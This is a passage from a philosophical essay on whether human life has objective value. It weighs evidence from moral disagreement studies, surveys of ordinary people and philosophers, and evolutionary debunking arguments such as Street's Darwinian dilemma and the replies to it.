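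In 1997 the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment on attitudes to killing. They had sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had been having an affair with the applicant's fiancée, had boasted about it in a bar and had challenged the applicant to come outside. Companies in the South and West answered more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant instead admitted to stealing cars, the regions hardly differed.

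John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that Northerners and Southerners disagree about value here, because it is hard to name a fact on which they differ. A realist can answer that they may disagree about whether ignoring an insult invites more violence. People can also sympathize with a killer and still think he did wrong. The experiment gives some support to Mackie's third premise, because it suggests that attitudes to violence come partly from regional custom, but nobody in it denied that the dead man's life had mattered.

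### One life against five in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues studied a disagreement about when to sacrifice a life. They used answers from 70,000 visitors to a website about moral dilemmas, who chose what a man should do as a runaway trolley headed for five workers. In the first case, he could switch it to another track, where it would kill one worker. In the second, the other track looped back to the five, but the one worker's body would stop the trolley before it reached them. In the third, he could save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

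On average across the 42 countries, 81 percent chose to sacrifice one person in the first case, 72 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third. People in every country put the cases in the same order, but the percentages varied a good deal. For example, people in China were much less willing to make the sacrifice than people in the United States. About a third of the participants were young men with a college education, so we can't assume they were typical of their countries.

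Awad and colleagues think the shared order probably comes from the way human minds work, not from local customs. People everywhere may be detecting a real moral difference between switching a trolley and pushing a man to his death, as a realist might hope, or they may share an error. For example, the Moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky to people in many countries, though its size hasn't changed.

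The differences between countries come closer to supporting Mackie's argument. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for five in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 in the first case. The researchers suggest that people who can't easily replace their friends avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy, and other studies have found that people place less trust in those who favor the sacrifice. If that is right, part of the variation has nothing to do with evidence about morality. Still, a correlation among countries doesn't establish the cause. And people on both sides can think that all six lives are precious, since someone may refuse to push the man because of what his life is worth.

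### Agreeing on rights without agreeing on reasons

On December 10, 1948, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and that everyone has a right to life. Forty-eight countries voted in favor, none voted against, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

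At the time, it was unclear whether people of different cultures could agree on such a list. In a 1947 statement quoted by Curry and colleagues, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that what one society considers a human right "may be regarded as anti-social by another people". (In 1999 the association adopted a declaration supporting human rights.) Also in 1947, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, sent scholars and public figures a questionnaire about the philosophical basis of human rights.

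The replies differed widely. Mohandas Gandhi wrote that he had learned from his mother that all rights come from doing one's duty. The Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo explained that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights as Western ones did, but had long accepted that people could overthrow a bad ruler. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that universal natural rights had no sound basis in philosophy or history, and that lists of rights expressed the needs of a particular period.

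In his introduction to the replies UNESCO published, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told of a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They explained that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought such agreement was enough for practical purposes, but he did not consider all the reasons equally good, because he believed that natural law was the true basis of human rights.

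The delegates who drafted the Declaration avoided the question too. Brazil proposed saying that human beings were created in the image of God, and an earlier draft said that people were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. The final text mentions neither God nor nature, so a believer, a Marxist and a follower of Confucius could all vote for it, and Ana and Ben could both sign it.

The Declaration is therefore good evidence that people can agree that everyone matters while disagreeing about what makes this true. It is weaker evidence that they converged on an objective truth. The delegates did not reach their conclusions independently. They negotiated a single text soon after a war that had shown all of them what happens when governments treat some people as worthless. Many of today's countries were colonies and had no vote. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who later collected the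 replies to UNESCO, found that most came from Europe and North America. Shared horror at the Nazis' crimes could explain the agreement whether or not human dignity is an objective fact. But a realist can say the horror was itself a way of recognizing what the victims were worth.

### What ordinary people think moral claims are

Some realists argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, and that we should take things to be as they seem until we have a reason not to. In the last twenty years or so, psychologists and philosophers have tested whether it does seem that way.

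Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. Sixty-eight percent said it was true that opening fire on a crowd is wrong. Only 2 percent said it was true that abortion is permissible, although most of the students agreed that it is. Just 13 of the 50 treated all the ethical statements alike.

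The students then learned that someone else had disagreed with them about some of the statements. They could say that the other person was surely mistaken or that possibly neither of them was mistaken. Goodwin and Darley combined each student's two answers into a score from 1 to 3, with 3 the most objective. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. In a second experiment with 76 students, ethical statements scored about as high as factual ones.

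But a person can call something true without thinking it objective. In the first experiment, 86 percent of the students answered "true" to a statement about driving on the left, which is a matter of convention. A smaller share answered "true" to a statement about shooting into a crowd. Similarly, someone who thinks each society decides what is right would say that a neighbor who approves of robbery is mistaken.

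Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, list ten problems with earlier studies. For example, researchers gave people no way to choose some forms of anti-realism and confused whether a claim is objective with whether it applies to everyone. Pölzler and Wright tried to do better by explaining the difference between moral claims and claims about morality, testing whether people understood it, and offering answers that matched the main philosophical positions. In one task, people chose whether moral facts were more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions.

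After excluding careless answers, Pölzler and Wright had 117 participants, some of them students in South Carolina and the rest people paid to do online tasks. When the questions were about morality in general, 77 percent of the answers were anti-realist. The most common view, at 36 percent, was that moral truth depends on one's culture, followed by the view that it depends on the individual, at 25 percent. Only 4 percent of the answers expressed error theory. Pölzler and Wright also counted as realists the people who thought moral facts depend on God's will. Such facts would fail the Euthyphro test, and without the people who held this view, only 13 percent of the answers would be realist.

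The results were even more one-sided for particular cases. Only 2 percent of answers treated a disagreement about refusing to hire someone because of race as a dispute over an objective fact. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 79 percent had said there could be a correct answer about whether racial discrimination is wrong. Some of the gap probably comes from people who think their culture makes the answer correct, but the gap is so large that the wording of the questions must matter too.

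Pölzler and Wright gave participants more anti-realist answers to choose from than realist ones, so people who chose at random would usually have seemed to be anti-realists. In a separate test of the questions about disagreement, however, most people gave realist answers about scientific statements. A deeper problem is that Pölzler and Wright told participants to set their own moral views aside. If Blackburn is right that "this would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is itself a moral view, these participants had set aside the views they needed to answer the questions.

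People's answers also depend on who is disagreeing. Hagop Sarkissian's *Aspects of Folk Morality* reviews experiments on this question. In one set, published in 2011, he and his colleagues asked about a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. Participants usually thought that if two people from their own culture disagreed about whether this was wrong, at least one had to be mistaken. They were less sure if one of the two belonged to an isolated tribe, and even less sure if one was an extraterrestrial with an alien psychology. They may have thought that moral truth varies between cultures, or doubted that an extraterrestrial would mean what we mean by "wrong".

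Most participants in these studies have been Americans. In 2015 the philosopher James Beebe and his colleagues reported that people in China, Poland and Ecuador resembled one another in when they treated moral statements as objective. They were more likely to do so if they felt strongly about an issue or thought their society agreed about it. Beebe notes that Goodwin and Darley had also found that perceived agreement made a difference. People may be treating agreement as a sign of objectivity, or confusing the two. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports that younger people attributed less objectivity to moral statements than older people did.

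These studies can't show whether human life has objective value, because people could be wrong about that. The studies matter because both sides rely on claims about how morality seems to people. If Pölzler and Wright's results are typical, realists lose the presumption in their favor. But the results also weaken error theory, because Mackie thought ordinary people claim objective truth for their moral judgments, and most of these participants said they don't.

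### What philosophers think

The latest large survey of philosophers dates from 2020, and 1,785 of them completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent anti-realism. A more detailed question gave these results, with some philosophers choosing more than one answer:

| View of morality | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
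| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Only 23 percent of the philosophers who received the survey completed it, and more than half of those who did worked in the United States. Among departments comparable to those in a 2009 survey, the balance between realism and anti-realism had shifted by about three points at most. Respondents agreed much more about some moral questions than about what morality is. For example, 82 percent thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances.

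Agreement among most experts is usually some evidence for a view, but how much depends on how they became experts and how they reach their views. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 percent of those who took a side accepted theism, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already believe in God are probably also more likely to choose the subject. Similarly, someone who thinks morality is an illusion may be less inclined to spend a career on ethics. Philosophers' judgments can also depend on things unrelated to the arguments. Among those who took a side, the share who would switch the trolley to save five people was 89 percent or 78 percent, depending on the order in which the survey asked about this case and the man on the bridge.

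The split over realism also raises a problem for the argument from disagreement. Philosophers have argued about objective values for more than two thousand years. If that were enough to show that there is no fact of the matter, there would be no fact about whether objective values exist, and error theory could not be true either. Mackie could answer that philosophers disagree about realism because the arguments are difficult, not because they live in different ways. A realist can reply that it is also difficult to work out what people owe to strangers, and that slave owners had more to lose by accepting that slavery was wrong than philosophers do by accepting the right answer about realism.

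## What the evolutionary origin of our concern for life shows

Every culture forbids at least some killing, and parents almost everywhere look after their children. Natural selection might explain this agreement even if no life had objective value.

### Why natural selection favors care for some lives

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors helping relatives, even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result. Suppose a gene inclines its carriers to help their relatives, and helping reduces the carrier's expected number of offspring by C and increases the relative's by B. The relative may have inherited a copy of the same gene from an ancestor they share. Biologists call the probability of this their relatedness, r. According to Hamilton's rule, the gene becomes more common if r × B is greater than C.

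Suppose a woman shares her food in a famine. As a result, she has on average one fewer child, and the person she feeds has three more.

| Who gets the food | Relatedness (r) | r × 3 | Does the gene spread? | Benefit needed for a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes | More than 2 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No | More than 8 |
| Stranger | About 0 | About 0 | No | No realistic benefit is enough |

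The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he wouldn't die for his brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) points out that saving that many relatives would only make up for the loss of his own genes. A rule of spreading one's genes would require him to die only to save at least three brothers or nine cousins.

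Selection can also favor help between people who aren't related, as the American biologist Robert Trivers explained in a 1971 paper on what he called reciprocal altruism. If a hunter gives away meat worth 1 to him and 3 to the person who receives it, he gains on average as long as the chance that the other will do the same for him is more than one in three. Selection therefore favors generosity toward people one will meet again, gratitude, and anger at those who take without giving. Our ancestors also spent most of their history in groups of typically no more than 200, so the people around them were mostly relatives or people who might return their help. Some biologists think that groups of helpful people also outlasted groups of selfish ones, though others doubt that this had much effect.

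We would therefore expect people to care about themselves, their relatives, those they cooperate with and their own small group. Singer and de Lazari-Radek add that we would not expect people to care at all about outsiders who will never cooperate with them, yet the claim that human life is precious applies to those outsiders too. So Hamilton's rule and reciprocity explain Ana's love for her brother much better than her concern for Ruth, who was a stranger when she arrived on the ward.

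But an inclination can also apply in cases where it doesn't bring the benefits that made it common. Reed warblers feed any chick that opens its beak in their nest, which is usually their own but sometimes a cuckoo. Similarly, people whose ancestors lived among relatives and allies might feel concern for anyone who is hurt. Evolution could then partly explain even Ana's concern for strangers, and culture or reasoning could explain the rest.

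### The Darwinian dilemma

Street turned explanations like these into an argument against realism:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Realists have to say whether this influence had anything to do with the objective truths about value that they believe in.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, and any that are true are true by luck.
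4. If it did have something to do with them, that must be because recognizing these truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But we can explain our values better without such truths.
5. So realists can't explain how we could know what is valuable, and we should reject realism.

To support the first premise, Street points to beliefs that people could have but rarely do. Hardly anyone thinks that a child's death is something to aim for, or that we should harm people because they have helped us. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, are also inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks we inherit inclinations rather than beliefs, and that our beliefs form around them. Male lions kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the mothers soon mate with them. If we had evolved like lions, we would probably think differently about infanticide.

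She admits that the details are speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about whether her hypotheses are plausible at all. But even if upbringing or culture shaped our values more than selection did, realists would still have to say whether those influences had anything to do with the truth about value.

To support the third premise, Street compares selection's influence on our values to wind and tides steering a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Realists can answer that we also reflect on our values and correct them. Street replies that when we reflect, we test some of our values against others. If selection distorted all of them, the values we use to correct the others are unreliable too.

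The fourth premise compares two scientific explanations. The realist's explanation is that parents came to believe their children's lives mattered because it was true, and recognizing this truth was useful. Street's explanation is that parents who believed it fed and defended their children, and so left more descendants. On this account, the belief linked a situation to a useful response, like the mechanism that makes a Venus flytrap close on an insect, and it would have worked equally well if the children's lives had no objective value.

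Our ancestors needed to recognize fires and predators to avoid being burned or eaten, but a truth about value poses no such danger. Many truths were no use to them, such as which low-frequency radio waves were passing by, and they never evolved a sense for those. The realist's explanation also fits poorly with our inclination to treat outsiders worse. Selection explains this inclination easily, since people in one's own group were more likely to be relatives or to return a favor. Realists who think that outsiders matter just as much can't say that we have this inclination because it is correct.

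Naturalists seem to have a better answer. If goodness consists of things like health and friendship, our ancestors clearly gained by noticing them. Street replies that we would also have to be right that goodness consists of those things, and that being right about this would not have helped anyone leave more descendants. If the naturalist answers that our attitudes determine what "good" refers to, then creatures with other attitudes would not be mistaken, and Street no longer counts the view as realism. According to Clarke-Doane, Timothy Williamson was answering this argument when he claimed that groups with different attitudes could each be stating objective truths.

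Richard Joyce makes a different argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He asks why people think in terms of duty at all. Ana, for example, believes she must check on Ruth even when she doesn't feel like it. Joyce thinks such beliefs helped our ancestors keep cooperating when they were tempted not to, and would have done so whether or not anyone really had duties. He compares this to learning that someone slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but if the pill is the only reason you think so, you should stop believing it until you find evidence.

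Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified unless we can find other support for them. Street finds that conclusion far-fetched and treats this as a reason to reject realism. As Kahane (2014) summarizes her argument in *Evolution and Impartiality*, realism and our evolutionary history together lead to moral skepticism, and moral skepticism is false, so realism is false unless we give up the theory of evolution. Someone more willing to accept skepticism could agree that realism and our evolutionary history lead to it, and side with Joyce.

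### Whether we can assume that survival is good

When two things regularly go together, usually one causes the other or consists of it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that neither option is open to David Enoch, who thinks that truths about value are not natural facts and cause nothing. But two things can also go together because of a third. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, and the storm doesn't make the barometer fall, but low air pressure explains both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an explanation of this kind:

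1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favored ancestors whose beliefs about value led them to do what helped them survive.
3. So it favored beliefs that led people toward something at least somewhat good.
4. So it is no accident that many of our beliefs about value are roughly right.

On this account, our beliefs about value can match the truths about value without anyone having to detect those truths. Enoch calls this match a "pre-established harmony", the phrase Leibniz used for his theory that God had arranged for mind and body to agree without affecting each other, though Enoch's version doesn't need God.

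Street thinks that such replies assume what is in question, since "survival is good" is the sort of belief that selection would have given us even if it were false. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* quotes an example from Darwin that shows how serious this problem is. Darwin thought that if we had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher of that species could assume that whatever keeps the hive going is good, including killing brothers, and conclude, as Enoch does, that selection had led her species to roughly the right beliefs.

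Philosophers who give this kind of answer, called third-factor theorists, reply that everyone has to assume something. We can't show that our eyes are reliable without relying on our eyes or our other senses, yet we don't conclude that we know nothing about tables. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a proof without assumptions. But it only lets Enoch keep his premise if he already finds it credible, and it gives Otto no reason to adopt it.

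The explanation also doesn't support everything Ana believes. Even if survival is good, it doesn't follow that every person matters for their own sake, and one belief that helped our ancestors survive was that outsiders matter less. Erik Wielenberg gave a similar reply in 2010 that starts from the premise that people have rights. That premise is closer to Ana's view, but for that reason it assumes more of what she is trying to defend.

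Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid assuming anything by considering two cases. Kahane explains the argument with the example of pain. If pain is bad, then selection led us to a true belief by making us avoid it. If pain isn't bad, our beliefs about value are badly mistaken, but they would be mistaken even if nobody had heard of evolution. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. But the argument doesn't show which case is true, which is what Ana wants to know.

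Realists often think pain is their best example, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street asks what they mean by pain. If it is a sensation that someone could enjoy, then a patient with a broken leg could take a miracle drug and come to like it, and it is hard to believe he would still have a reason to get rid of the feeling itself. If pain has to be a sensation that the person dislikes, then its badness depends on an attitude. A realist could accept this and claim only that pain's badness doesn't depend on our beliefs and judgments. That position is reasonable, but it makes some value depend on how creatures feel, and it doesn't address whether Ruth matters.

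### Whether reason escapes the argument

The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is the hardest moral belief to explain by natural selection. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think this counts in favor of the belief. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), they draw on Sidgwick's work to argue that selection would not have favored universal benevolence, the principle that each individual's good is equally important, because acting on it usually means having fewer descendants. They think we grasp this principle by reason. Selection favored the ability to reason because it is useful, but people can also use it for things that don't help them survive, such as proving Fermat's last theorem.

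Street had already considered the idea that we recognize value with an ability that evolved for something else. She thinks an ability to recognize objective values would have to be as specialized as an eye, and that nothing so complicated appears as a mere side effect. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that general reasoning is enough. But reasoning about what to do has to start from some values, and if selection supplied those, extending them to more people may only spread the original error. Their argument also requires that universal benevolence have no evolutionary explanation. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that universal benevolence is open to the same kind of challenge as self-interest, and Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, sets out a possible evolutionary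 explanation of it.

The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that egoism, the view that we should pursue only our own good, would be just as safe, because selection favors care for relatives and so wouldn't lead people to pure egoism either. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied that looking after oneself normally helps one have descendants, while making sacrifices for strangers seldom does. Crisp also pointed out that our ability to do arithmetic is useful for survival, but this makes nobody doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answered that arithmetic would not have helped our ancestors if it had given them wrong answers, whereas false moral beliefs could have helped them as much as true ones. They call their case against egoism "persuasive but not decisive".

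Crisp (2025) returns to the debate in a paper with the same title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and now leans toward de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side. He imagines one planet where rational beings waste value for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish, and he has more doubts about the rationality of the first group. But he still rejects de Lazari-Radek and Singer's suggestion that the major religious traditions agree on universal benevolence, because those traditions' teachings about helping others depend on roles and on returning favors. He also thinks that when equally good philosophers disagree, each should suspend judgment.

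Kahane makes the most damaging objection. Universal benevolence tells us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. To apply it to Ruth, we need to believe that pain is bad for her and that living would be good for her, and few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, it discredits these too, and the principle gives us no guidance. If it doesn't, people can also go on thinking that their own children matter more. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied that if every theory of what is good for people has an evolutionary explanation, this doesn't count against any one of them more than the others. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. When they discover that they were all brainwashed, they shouldn't just resume the argument.

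### Whether the argument undermines itself

Vavova thinks there are two ways to understand the challenge and neither succeeds. In the first, evolution leaves us with no good reason to think our moral beliefs are true, and a reason counts as good only if it doesn't assume any moral belief. But by that standard we have no good reason to trust our senses either, because any evidence that they are reliable comes from our senses. That would discredit everything we believe, including the theory of evolution.

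In the second, evolution gives us a positive reason to think our moral beliefs are false. Vavova argues that to show this, the challenger has to know that the beliefs that helped our ancestors differ from the true ones. We think they differ in some cases. For example, selection may have made people suspicious of those who look different, and we think racial discrimination is wrong. But that is a moral belief, and the challenger has told us to set all our moral beliefs aside. If we know nothing about morality, we can't know that selection led us away from the moral truth.

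A supporter of Joyce could reply that we can tell a pill is a bad way of finding out who won at Waterloo without knowing who won. We only need to know that the pill would have had the same effect whoever won. Similarly, we might know that selection would have given us the same beliefs about value whatever the truth was. This seems a good reply to Vavova's second point. But basic moral truths may not be able to vary the way the result of a battle can. If it couldn't have been false that Ruth matters, it isn't clear what it means to ask what we would have believed if she didn't.

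Mathematics raises the same difficulty. People often say that our ancestors needed true beliefs about numbers, because someone who saw one lion go behind a bush, then another, and concluded that none were there would probably have been killed. In a 2012 paper comparing morality and mathematics, Clarke-Doane replied that the person needed to be right about how many lions there were, which doesn't depend on whether numbers exist as objects. If so, the evolutionary argument may threaten realism about mathematics as well as morality. This makes its conclusion harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

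Vavova accepts more limited arguments of this kind. Employers who read identical résumés preferred applicants with stereotypically white names to those with stereotypically Black names. An employer who learns this has reason to distrust her own rankings, because she already believes that a name is irrelevant to the job. Someone who discovers that he cares less about foreign patients could reason the same way if he already believes that nationality doesn't affect how much a person matters. Neither needs a theory of how the bias evolved. Vavova thinks such arguments typically don't need one, and that they get weaker as they call more of our beliefs into question.

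### What the argument would do to each position

If Street's argument worked, it would hurt realists most, because they think the truth about value doesn't depend on our attitudes and so have to explain why our attitudes match it. Ana might still be right about Ruth, but she would be like someone who had taken the Napoleon pill. Religious realists could say that God guided evolution so that we would recognize one another's worth, or revealed it to us in some other way. That would explain the match, but only people with other reasons to believe in God would accept it, and religious realists would still have to explain why God let selection make us so suspicious of outsiders.

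Street's own constructivism doesn't face this problem, because it makes the truth about a person's reasons depend on that person's values, whatever part selection played in shaping them. Korsgaard avoids it too, because she argues from the fact that we value anything at all, wherever our particular values came from. Relativists also avoid it. Error theorists might even welcome the argument, because it helps to explain why so many people believe in objective values that, on their view, don't exist.

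Expressivists also seem safe, because they don't think moral attitudes have to match separate facts. But Blackburn wants to say that Ruth's life would be precious even if nobody thought so, so someone can ask him how selection happened to give us the right attitudes. He would probably answer that caring for one another is right and that selection made us care. This sounds like Enoch's answer, though Blackburn isn't trying to explain a connection with facts outside our attitudes. Street left his view aside in 2006, but according to Kahane, she has since used "realism" broadly enough to include some views like it.

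Giving up realism creates a problem for people who think that everyone matters. If value depends on our attitudes, it depends partly on the preference for our own relatives and allies that selection helped to produce. Kahane thinks that on a view like Street's, we can be confident that suffering is bad, but strict impartiality becomes very hard to defend. Ben can still say that strangers matter for their own sake, because he cares about them and would continue to if he reflected on it, but he can't say that everyone else would reach the same conclusion by reflecting on their own values.

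The evolutionary origin of our concern for life doesn't show that human life has no value. If a pill made you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, he would still have lost, and Kahane stresses that an evolutionary explanation can at most take away our justification for a moral belief, not show that the belief is false. Facts about selection are also descriptive, so by Hume's law they don't entail that life is precious or that it isn't. Street herself relies on the premise that we know some things are valuable. Without it, she would have no reason to reject realism rather than accept skepticism. Suppose Otto says that people care about one another only because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, and that therefore nobody matters. He needs the further premise that if selection explains why we care about something, that thing doesn't matter. But selection also explains why he minds being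 in pain, so he would have to conclude that his own pain doesn't matter either.
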